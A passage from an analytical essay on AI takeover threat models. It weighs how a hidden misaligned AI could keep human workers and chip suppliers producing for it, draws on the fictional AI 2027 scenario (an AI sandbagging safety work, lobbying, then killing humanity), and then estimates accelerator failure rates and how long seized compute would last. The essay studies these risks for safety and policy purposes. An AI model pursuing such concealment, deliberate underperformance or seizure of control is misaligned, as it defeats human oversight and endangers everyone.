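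The Existential Risk Observatory makes this point in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. The comparison leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion. Germany also had an army on Dutch soil, while an AI might have only servers that its opponents could switch off. Still, conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer, and they usually want them to go back to work.

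The Observatory adds that an AI with secure control could wait decades for robots to replace its workers and only then decide whether to keep people alive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a similar plan, in which the AI takes over a country, builds robotic infrastructure and then releases biological weapons. Chips that wear out in five to seven years would not stop such a plan if the people under the AI's control kept making new ones.

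## The view that a takeover would keep the supply chain and its workers

An AI that could get people to keep making chips for it would not need to seize or build a factory. It would only need to control whoever decides where new chips go and what runs on them. The engineers at TSMC would come to work as before, perhaps without knowing that anything had changed. Those who expect this kind of takeover agree with AI Impacts that an AI would depend on people for years, but they think a capable AI would plan for this dependence.

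### How many people an AI needs

An AI would stop depending on people once it became self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this as the point at which AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point by 2036, while Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is about 50 years away.

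The definition depends on what jobs AI systems are doing, as well as on what they could do. Suppose an AI is clever enough to run every power station through robots, but people still do the work by hand. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. Cotra doubts that AI companies and their suppliers would take more than a couple of years to automate once the technology was ready. She also expects a period when nobody can tell how replaceable the last few workers are. An AI would presumably be unsure too, which would give it a reason to keep the workers longer than it needed them.

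Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical work. For that reason, she writes in Asterisk, weaker milestones will probably matter more to policymakers than full AI self-sufficiency. These milestones concern how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those people need special expertise or can just follow the AI's instructions.

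Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but they disagree about how far it could fall. Cotra asks Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do every job at a reasonable cost, but only with tens of millions of workers. He points out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

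Cotra replies that she means thousands of people alongside millions of robots, with the people doing the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee still doesn't believe it, because those people would have to be on site all over the world. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone must be at the mine there. Other people have to climb telephone poles to replace cables. He isn't sure whether the AI would need millions of people or hundreds of millions.

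Lee counts the jobs in a modern civilisation, but an AI wouldn't need most of what a modern civilisation makes, such as furniture or cosmetics. Its workers would still need food, housing and medicine, and Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, doubts that anyone can neatly separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee is probably right about any supply chain that resembles today's. Cotra's figure of thousands would require a much narrower economy and better robots than anyone has now.

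Whether force would work depends on the number of workers. Suppose one worker in a thousand is willing to commit sabotage. A workforce of 20 million would then include 20,000 saboteurs spread across many countries, while a workforce of 2,000 would include two, and the AI could keep everyone on a few guarded sites. Cotra therefore worries about coerced people and willing defectors once the number falls to thousands or hundreds.

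A small workforce is easy to control only if its members are replaceable, though. If 500 engineers were the only people who could repair a certain machine, they could stop production by staying at home. An AI that could talk any healthy adult through the repair could replace them. At present the AI would need a huge workforce with many specialists, so it could hardly rely on force. Most of the workers would have to work willingly, or without knowing whom they were working for.

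### How control could pass while production continues

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes in detail how this might happen. An American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AIs, and one of them, Agent-4, secretly pursues its own goals. Agent-4 stays in its data centre rather than trying to escape, because as long as OpenBrain trusts it, the company will give it more responsibility and let it design its successor.

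A chipmaker that gets a large order from a regular customer such as OpenBrain has no reason to ask whether a person or an AI decided to place it. The AI could also have OpenBrain pay suppliers in advance for extra capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading AI developer will be using about 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, through ordinary contracts and some data centres of its own. Buying the chip factories themselves would be much harder, since governments would probably block the sale of TSMC or ASML.

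A government could unintentionally give an AI even more computing power. In the scenario, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. If China threatened to catch up, the government would take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. An AI that controlled OpenBrain would then control that computing power too.

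Stalin became a dictator in much this way, without superhuman abilities. As General Secretary of the Communist Party he already had a good deal of power, and he increased it by promoting loyal allies and breaking with them when it suited him. He was also patient. Others, such as Trotsky, had dealt with the logistics of the civil war, and Stalin took over an existing state and industrial base. An AI in a similar position wouldn't have to build a civilisation either. However, Soviet industry in the 1920s was far simpler than the chip industry and lay within one country, so taking power in Moscow was enough to control it.

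Successful coups often involve little fighting. The plotters win when officials and soldiers come to expect everyone else to obey the plotters, and most factories and shops have no reason to close. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, they argue that this danger closely resembles the danger of an AI seizing power for itself. The report is mainly about taking over one country, though they think someone could take over the world in a similar way. A coup in the United States alone would leave the coup's leaders dependent on Taiwan for new chips.

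Money could also win over the workers. In AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI plans the economy, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high salaries and company shares. Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed as its successor, uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them how to build its factories. This resembles Cotra's picture of workers with earpieces, except that these workers have chosen to come. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

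Agent-5 gets this far by lobbying. It gives politicians excellent advice, subtly slanted, and arranges favours between them. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. The scenario is meant to make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so it doesn't assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI that practises running the supply chain by itself. Agent-5, by contrast, only has to hide what it intends to do later, because the factories, orders and wages are real and governments have approved them. The table shows how its dependence on people falls over the story.

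| Date in AI 2027 | What the AI controls | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity | Run the economy, and could shut the AI down |
| December 2027 | The trust of senior officials, who rely on its advice | Run the economy, with probably their last plausible chance of keeping control |
| End of 2028 | Planning in the special economic zones | Build factories to its instructions |
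| Late 2029 | Zones around the world, full of robots | Supply a few niche goods |
| Mid-2030 | Everything | Nothing, because it kills them |

### What the scenarios assume about chip supply

The AIs in this story can wait because new chips keep arriving. Dean projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He gets this rate by multiplying the yearly growth in the number of chips, adjusted for size (1.65-fold), by the yearly growth in the power of a chip of a given size (1.35-fold). The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He forecast a total of 18 million for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold.

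The faster chip production grows, the more an AI would lose by interrupting it. In Dean's figures, 60 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents are made in 2027. If an AI seized every AI chip in the world at the end of 2026 and wrecked the supply chain, it would have 40 million. If it instead waited a year and gained influence over the chips' owners, it could affect how 100 million are used, with more on order.

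The forecast includes no war or blockade that would cut American companies off from their suppliers. Dean expects advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production instead. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. SK Hynix in South Korea has about 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor. An AI that follows the AI 2027 strategy therefore needs both companies to keep delivering at least until it has built something better.

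In AI 2027, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and hawks in the Chinese government urge action against Taiwan. If the hawks had prevailed, OpenBrain would have lost most of its new chips before Agent-5 existed. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, another fictional scenario, America has lost most of its Taiwanese supply by early 2026, and the leading laboratory scavenges existing chips instead of ordering new ones. An AI that captured that laboratory would get a stock of chips that hardly grew, and would have much less reason to wait.

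An AI that took over only China would have a chip industry under a single government, but an inferior one. In AI 2027, China sends all the new chips it can make or smuggle from Taiwan to one site, which has 10% of the world's AI computing power. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* assumes that China is 15 years behind in lithography, the printing of patterns on chips, and then advances twice as fast as ASML did. At that rate, China would need about seven and a half years to reach ASML's present position, and ASML would have advanced further by then.

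### Refusal, borders and discovery

Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. Workers might strike or deliberately do the work badly, and foreign suppliers could stop shipping parts. An AI that announced it now ruled the world would probably meet a lot of this resistance, and would have trouble suppressing it all with tens of millions of workers to manage.

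But workers can only resist a takeover they know about. The people in AI 2027's economic zones think they have well-paid jobs in a programme their own governments support. To resist, any who suspected the truth would have to give up a large salary and persuade others to do the same without proof. Workers could more easily resist an AI that ruled openly, although people have often kept working under governments they hated. Sabotage would still be a danger, because a minority of workers could carry it out.

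The supply chain also crosses borders, so an AI with great influence in Washington might still need the cooperation of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests that this is less of an obstacle than it looks. The essay describes a proposal for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new AI chips. It calls this part of the plan "easy" because only a few companies can design such chips, only a few factories can make them, and all of them are in the United States, China or client states.

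If this is right, an AI that had captured the governments of both great powers would have the whole supply chain within reach. But "easy" seems too strong. Taiwan and the Netherlands have voters and interests of their own, and the American government has to negotiate with them. They would be more likely to accept an American request than an AI's demand, so the AI would do best to have the American government make the request. That would work only if people in the allied countries believed Americans were still in charge.

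A lot depends on how long the AI can keep its secret. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1% each month. An AI that needs to hide for three years has about a 70% chance of succeeding, but over 20 years the chance falls to about 9%. The real risk would vary, perhaps rising as more people dealt with the AI or falling as the AI gained influence over the press and the police. But slow progress in robotics would make concealment much riskier, because the AI would need people for longer.

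Exposure doesn't always lead to action, though. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it has been deliberately doing the work badly. A whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times. OpenBrain's oversight committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A real committee might vote the other way, but people could plausibly demand very strong evidence before switching off such a valuable AI.

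The AI also has to hide only until people can no longer stop it, even if it still needs workers after that. From then on, the workers only have to obey. By 2029 in the story, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but nobody can do anything about it, and a few industries still sell goods to the robot economy. Agent-5 is therefore in danger for a much shorter time than it uses human labour.

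### Losing control before AI can do without people

In AI 2027, people probably lose their last chance of control in December 2027, and the AI kills them about two and a half years later. The interval is short because the scenario assumes extremely fast progress in robotics. If Lee is right about robots, the interval could last for decades. People would then be safe from deliberate extermination for much longer, since the AI would still need them. But they might lose control almost as early as in the scenario, because an AI needs political influence and computing power to gain control, and neither requires advanced robots.

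For this reason, Cotra says people shouldn't wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. From an estimate of when AI could run the chip industry without human labour, people can judge roughly when human extinction would become practical for it, but not how long they have to prevent a takeover.

If this kind of takeover goes to plan, the physical lifetime of chips matters little, because TSMC keeps shipping new ones. It starts to matter if people discover the AI while they still control the factories and can cut off deliveries.

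## How long accelerators last

Once deliveries stop, a seized stock of chips can only shrink. How fast it shrinks depends on how many chips fail permanently each year. That number is hard to find because companies that run large clusters have published a lot about how often chip faults interrupt their work, but very little about how many chips they throw away.

### How often chips interrupt training

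The best-known estimate goes back to a single training run at Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which 16,384 H100s trained one language model together. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Most of the others came from software bugs, network equipment, maintenance and smaller GPU faults. (The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but it is 35.3%. The paper's percentages add up to only 95%, and correcting this one brings them to 100%.)

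A journalist at Tom's Hardware, Anton Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, used these counts to estimate that about 9% of the chips would fail each year:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

Shilov triples the annual failure rate to get 27% after three years. The correct figure is about 25%, because fewer working accelerators remain each year to fail.

The 9% would be the annual failure rate only if each of the 220 interruptions had been caused by a different chip failing permanently. But a chip that hangs often works again after a reset, and a technician can push a loose one back into its socket. One bad chip can also stop the training several times before anyone removes it. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automatic systems handled everything else. That doesn't prove the faulty chips recovered, since such systems can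 also restart the training on different machines.

Meta has since reduced the rate considerably. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 205 of the newer job's 678 interruptions. Shilov's calculation would give a rate of about 3% a year for this job instead of 9%. Meta had fixed some common faults and was taking malfunctioning GPUs out of service sooner. Much of the original 9% therefore probably reflected how well Meta managed its chips rather than how long they could last.

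A few bad machines can also inflate the number of interruptions. In the newer job, wrong numerical results caused 37 interruptions, and Meta's engineers traced all of them to seven servers.

Interruption rates also vary a lot from month to month. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. One cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 days of server time and the other had 2.3. Staff replaced GPUs about three times as often on the first, perhaps because its users worked them harder. The first cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the period. A software bug caused one bad stretch, and a handful of servers with faulty network links caused another. The recorded rate sometimes rose because Meta had added a test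 that detected previously uncounted faults. Estimating a yearly rate from any 54 days is therefore risky.

The most alarming published figure is from IBM, which reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If every failure were a dead chip, between 22% and 46% of the chips would be gone within a year. But the figure covers hardware failures in general, and a server contains many parts besides its GPUs. Many of the failures needed a visit from the manufacturer to repair.

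### How often operators replace chips

Replacements are a much better guide to how long chips last. Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, is one of the few places with published counts for recent chips. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied its 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. (Delta also has some A40s, for which they give no replacement count.)

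The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, but the operators replaced only four A100s, about 0.4% a year, all because they would no longer start. They replaced two H100s, about 0.8% a year, both because of memory faults. With so few replacements, chance strongly affects these rates, and the true rate for the H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

Delta's chips were also used less heavily than most. The A100s were busy about half the time and the H100s about 41%, while Meta's research clusters were more than 80% full. Even so, heavier use alone is unlikely to raise the failure rate from below 1% to 9%.

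The best records of aging chips come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice on their mechanical assembly and once on their circuit boards. Titan's records list more than 30,000 different GPUs (Min, 2023, *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*), so the operators must have installed at least 11,000 replacements.

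Titan shows the risk of holding millions of copies of the same chip, because a flaw in one part of the design can affect thousands of them at about the same age. Unlike Titan's operators, someone cut off from suppliers could not order new boards. A seized stock that included several designs, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, would be less likely to fail all at once.

*SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of the Titan data with 19,319 GPUs. Of these, 22% had at least one of two kinds of error. The first was a serious memory error for 3,093 GPUs and a lost connection to the server for 1,127. If a typical GPU had been running for about six years, the rate was roughly 4% a year. Both kinds of error can lead operators to replace a GPU, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but they don't always mean it is dead.

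| Source | Chips | What counts as a failure | Failures per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | GPU or memory fault that stopped training | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | GPU or memory fault that stopped training | 3% |
| *SSH-Net* | 19,319 GPUs in Titan | First serious memory or connection error | About 4% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | Replacement | 0.8% |
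| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | Replacement | 0.4% |

For a well-maintained data centre, 1% or 2% a year therefore seems a more likely death rate than 9%, at least while the chips are fairly new.

### Why chips fail early, and why they wear out

Some chips leave the factory with hidden defects and fail within weeks or months. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, says faulty GPUs were more likely because the team's cluster was brand new. Heavy AI training can also expose defects that factory tests would probably miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Early failures would matter for a stock seized at the end of 2025, because chip designers had sold about two-thirds of it during that year. The holder might lose more chips in the first few months than later, and the remaining stock would then be more reliable.

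Chips that survive their first months fail at a lower and steadier rate. Many of the faults in this period do no lasting damage. For example, cosmic rays and random effects of heat can flip a bit in a chip's memory, but a reset clears the error. Other faults need someone to fix them, such as when repeated heating and cooling loosens a GPU's electrical contacts until the server can no longer detect it.

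Chips eventually wear out. The current in a chip's wires slowly pushes metal atoms along until a wire breaks, a process called electromigration. Voltage gradually damages the thin insulating layers inside transistors. Repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder that joins the chip to its board. All of this happens faster in a chip that runs hot.

Titan's GPUs show that heat can shorten a chip's life. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, so the GPUs near the top ran warmer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reproduces a survival chart in which more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom third of the cabinets survived for three years. After six years, over 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions in that third were still working, but only a little over 60% of those in the warmest. If 95% of the warmest GPUs had also survived for three years, their failure rate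 must then have risen from less than 2% a year to about 14%. In the coolest positions the rate hardly changed. A stock of chips could therefore have few failures for three years and then start to fail quickly, particularly if it was poorly cooled.

Memory may be the first part to wear out in newer chips. An H100 on Delta had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of running, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. The H100 has more than twice as much memory, and Cui and colleagues suspect that its extra memory stacks make it harder to cool. Both chips can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100, and a chip that has used up its spares becomes much less dependable. Row replacements and other safeguards limited the damage from 92% of the H100s' memory errors.

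Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100's generation and use more power, have been in service for only about two years, so nobody can know yet how well they will work after six.

### The claim that chips last one to three years

News articles often say that AI chips last only one to three years. This claim comes from one person, quoted in a 2024 Twitter post by an anonymous investor called Tech Fund, who described the person as a principal architect for generative AI at Google's parent company, Alphabet. That person said that a GPU in a cloud data centre, busy 60% to 70% of the time, typically lasts one or two years, and three at most. Shilov, who reported the claim, said he could not confirm the person's identity but found the claim plausible because a GPU that gives off 700 watts of heat is under a lot of stress.

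Goedecke thinks the quotation came from Tegus, a company that pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Insiders who sound confident are more likely to get another interview, so they have a reason to give definite answers even when they aren't sure. He also points out that the architect would naturally have given Google's real failure rate if they had known it.

Other public statements suggest that chips last longer, but they also leave a lot out. According to Goedecke, Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that Amazon had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest were nearly six years old. But Google's statement doesn't include how many TPUs of the same age had already failed. Amazon may have replaced individual GPUs inside servers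 that it kept, or used spare A100s that it had in storage. Both companies also benefit financially if investors believe that chips last a long time.

Even with these doubts, three years can't be a physical limit. Fewer than 1% of Delta's A100s needed replacing in almost two and a half years. Most of Titan's GPUs in the bottom third of the cabinets lasted six years. Goedecke also mentions Summit, a supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and found no sign that its owners had bought a second set. The architect may have meant that companies choose to replace their GPUs within three years, which is much more plausible.

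### How fast a seized stock would shrink

If a fraction *r* of the chips fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table shows this share for four rates. Delta's replacements suggest a rate of about 1% for well-maintained chips that aren't too old. Titan's errors suggest 4%, and the Llama 3 interruptions give 9%. The 20% rate is a guess for data centres with bad cooling and hardly any maintenance.

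| Annual failure rate | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 4% | 88% | 82% | 66% | 17 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

Someone who seized 10 million H100-equivalents would still have about 3.9 million after ten years if 9% failed each year, and about 1.1 million if 20% did. A half-life of several decades, which some people expect, would require an annual failure rate of about 2% or less throughout. AI Impacts' lifetime of five to seven years is reasonable as the time it takes for half the chips to fail at 9% to 13% a year, but far too short as the time it takes for nearly all of them to fail.

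The table assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is probably too optimistic for the later years. Suppose the failure rate is 4% a year for six years and then jumps to 20% as the chips wear out. After six years, 78% would still be working, but after ten years only 32% would be, compared with 66% if the rate had stayed at 4%. So the figures for three and five years are more reliable than the figures for ten. Claims about what would be left after 20 or 50 years are guesswork, because nobody has run a large number of AI chips for that long.

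### Looking after chips without technicians

All the failure rates above come from places where people were available to do repairs. An AI that had lost its human workers could still reset a chip or restart a server, which clears many errors. It could also test for chips that keep running but give wrong answers. Meta's engineers built a tool for this that runs the same training on different servers and compares the results. But if a chip's connector came loose, the AI would lose the use of that chip until it had a robot that could push the connector back in.

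For Delta's A100s, these losses would have been small. The system recorded ten occasions when a GPU lost its connection to its server. If all ten losses had been permanent and had affected different chips, the yearly loss would have risen from 0.4% to about 1.3%.

Servers could be a bigger problem than chips. If 4% of GPUs fail each year, 82% still work after five years, but only about a fifth of eight-GPU servers still have all eight working. An AI that needs eight GPUs to run one copy of itself could use the incomplete servers only if it could divide its work differently or move GPUs between them. With robots or human helpers, it could build complete servers from the parts of broken ones. For example, two servers that had each lost four GPUs could be combined into one working server, with some spare parts left over.

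Power supplies, pumps and network switches might also fail before the chips do. In the training job described by Salpekar and colleagues, cooling caused only 2 of 678 interruptions, but Meta had staff to maintain the cooling system. If a pump that cools a thousand GPUs breaks, all of them have to shut down, undamaged but unusable until somebody repairs the pump.

Network failures do the most harm when the chips have to work together. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure of some kind every 18 minutes. If restarting takes 10 minutes, the job makes progress only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that the others can continue when one fails. An AI that ran thousands of separate copies of itself would need fewer long-distance connections, and a failed server would stop only the copies on it. A holder could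 therefore use an ageing stock to run existing models long after it had become poorly suited to training new ones.

The holder could also make the chips last longer by using them less or by lowering their power limits, which makes them slower but cooler. A rough engineering rule is that many kinds of wear happen half as fast if the temperature falls by 10 °C. Shilov's unnamed architect said that using GPUs less would prolong their lives, but cloud companies don't want to do this because they need to earn back what they paid. Someone who had stolen the chips would have no purchase price to earn back.

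The holder could also keep some chips switched off. Suppose it has 10 million chips, and 9% of the running ones fail each year. If all of them run, about half have failed after seven years. If only 5 million run and the rest are spares, 450,000 fail each year and the spares can replace them for about 11 years. This assumes that stored chips don't deteriorate, so the real figure would be a little lower. But for the first seven years, the holder would have less computing power than if all the chips were running. Saving chips makes sense for an AI that expects to wait a long time, but not for one that has to win a conflict within a year or two.

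### Why companies replace chips that still work

Cloud companies usually have financial reasons to retire chips before they break. In 2025, investors and researchers began to argue about how quickly the chips lose their value. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 and spreads the cost over six years records a $5,000 expense each year. If it spread the cost over three years, the annual expense would be $10,000 and its reported profits would be lower.

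Some critics think the longer schedules are misleading. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, written by Mihir Kshirsagar in December 2025, argues that a chip is competitive for advanced AI work for only one or two years, while companies spread its cost over five or six. Nvidia replies that a GPU that no longer trains the best models can still do less demanding work, first running models that answer users' questions and later doing scientific computing.

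Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough buyers for these old chips. Nvidia's data-centre business was selling more than $115 billion of equipment a year, and the market for used chips was only a fraction of that. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and a network, and the companies that have these are mostly trying to sell old chips of their own. Nvidia also brings out a better generation every 12 to 18 months, so more used chips may arrive before the earlier ones have sold.

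Rental prices give this argument some support. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent at the peak and $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 cost $1.35. The H100 had therefore lost about three-quarters of its earning power, although the $8 price dated from a severe shortage and was unlikely to last.

Kshirsagar goes further and says that rents had fallen to little more than the cost of running the chips, which seems doubtful. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment uses about 1.45 kilowatts, or perhaps 2 with cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 20 cents an hour. Owners also have to pay for staff and buildings, but a rent of $2.10 leaves a lot of room for those costs. At these rents, it was still worth running an H100 the owner already had, and probably an A100 too, even if the rent was too low to justify the purchase price.

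Limited electricity is a stronger reason to replace old chips. Many data centres can't get more power, so an old chip takes up electricity that a better chip could use. According to Goedecke, a Blackwell B100 reportedly uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, or 2.5 times as much per watt. A company with a fixed power supply could therefore more than double its output by replacing all its A100s with B100s. Princeton CITP cites an index that rates Blackwell as about 25 times as efficient as older chips. The two figures can't be for the same kind of work, but even the smaller gain could be reason enough for a company to scrap A100s in perfect condition.

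Amazon's statement suggests that in early 2026 this hadn't happened on a large scale. Demand for computing power was so high that companies kept their old chips running while buying new ones. If demand fell, they might retire the old chips quickly, or they might stop buying new ones and make the old ones last. Goedecke expects companies short of money to do the latter.

### Which of these reasons would matter to someone who seized chips

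Most of the usual reasons for retiring AI chips wouldn't apply to a holder who was cut off from new chips and ran the old ones until they broke. Accounting schedules and resale prices don't matter to a holder who paid nothing for the chips and doesn't intend to sell them. A low rental price doesn't matter either if the holder uses all the computing power itself.

An AI that secretly controlled a company would behave differently, because it would still have the company's customers and suppliers. It would probably replace old chips as often as its competitors did, because otherwise it would lose money and people might ask why. The same goes for a political faction that took over a country and let the cloud companies keep operating. Commercial lifetimes are a better guide than physical ones to how long these holders would keep their chips, at least until someone cuts off their supplies.

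A shortage of electricity could affect any of them. The 10 million H100-equivalents in the simple case need about 11 gigawatts before cooling. If the holder could secure only 2 gigawatts, it would run the most efficient chips, as a company would, but store the others instead of scrapping them. It could run about 1.8 million chips and keep more than 8 million as spares. At a failure rate of 9%, it would need about 160,000 replacements a year, so the spares would last for 50 years if they didn't deteriorate in storage. The holder would have to worry about its power stations and cooling equipment long before it ran out of chips.

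## How soon new chips would outnumber seized ones

At the 9% annual failure rate that the Llama 3 interruptions suggest, someone who seized chips and couldn't get new ones would still have 91% of them after a year. In that year, everyone else might buy more chips than were seized. That depends on how much computing power the factories add each year compared with how much already exists.

### How fast production is growing

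The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The amount sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. That amount grew about sixfold in 2023, because companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for the stock and includes that rush.

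Growth since 2024 may have slowed, but the evidence is not statistically significant. There may also have been a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Google's supply was still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. All chip designers together had sold the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025.

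The flow of new computing power grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Together, these rates would multiply the flow by about 2.5 each year (1.7 × 1.49), although the 70% includes buildings and other equipment as well as chips.

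Spending can't grow this fast for long. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected yearly capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. A month later, it calculated that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would force them to borrow or draw on savings. Dean also expects the supply of silicon wafers to limit production after 2027, slowing growth in the number of chips made, adjusted for size, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold is therefore a reasonable assumption for a year or two, but doubtful for five.

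### Why older chips are worth less than their count suggests

Epoch AI's November 2026 growth figures give a rough idea of how much better the new chips are. In a year, capacity for running AI agents (AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing a program) grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure reflects a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic speed.

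Suppose the world starts with one unit of computing power and one unit of agent capacity. A year later it has 2.6 units of computing power and 4.6 of agent capacity, so the new chips have added 1.6 and 3.6 units. For each H100-equivalent, the new chips can therefore run about 2.25 times as many agents as the old ones. This assumes that the old chips kept working and that better software didn't let them run more agents than before.

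Tests of particular chips can show much larger differences. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents and measures how many a system can run at once without becoming too slow. It reports the result per megawatt because electricity often limits data centres. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300, a recent Blackwell system, and 2,600 for the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. The difference is 24-fold per megawatt and 41-fold per chip, although a Blackwell chip's rated speed is only a few times an H100's.

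Nvidia wants customers to buy its new chips, so it has a reason to publish a comparison that favors them. The test used a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suits a system of 72 closely connected chips much better than an older server with eight. A smaller model would probably narrow the gap.

Old chips stay useful for training somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. But the companies that trained these models could buy better chips.

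### A simple model of compute share

Suppose the seizure happens at the end of 2026. The holder gets some fraction of the world's chips and no new ones. Its rivals, meaning everybody else, keep the remaining chips and get every new chip the factories make.

The first step is to estimate how much the factories would make in 2027:

1. The stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13.3 million of them were sold that year.
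2. If sales grow 2.5-fold, 33.3 million are sold in 2026, and the stock at the end of the year is 53.3 million.
3. If sales grow 2.5-fold again, 83.3 million are sold in 2027, which is 1.56 times the whole stock at the time of the seizure.

Now call the stock at the time of the seizure 1, and let *f* be the fraction seized. With 9% of the old chips failing each year, the holder still has *f* × 0.91^*t* after *t* years. If sales grow smoothly, the rivals have by then bought 1.04 × (2.5^*t* − 1), which comes to 1.56 after one year and about 5.5 after two. The holder's share of the world's computing power is

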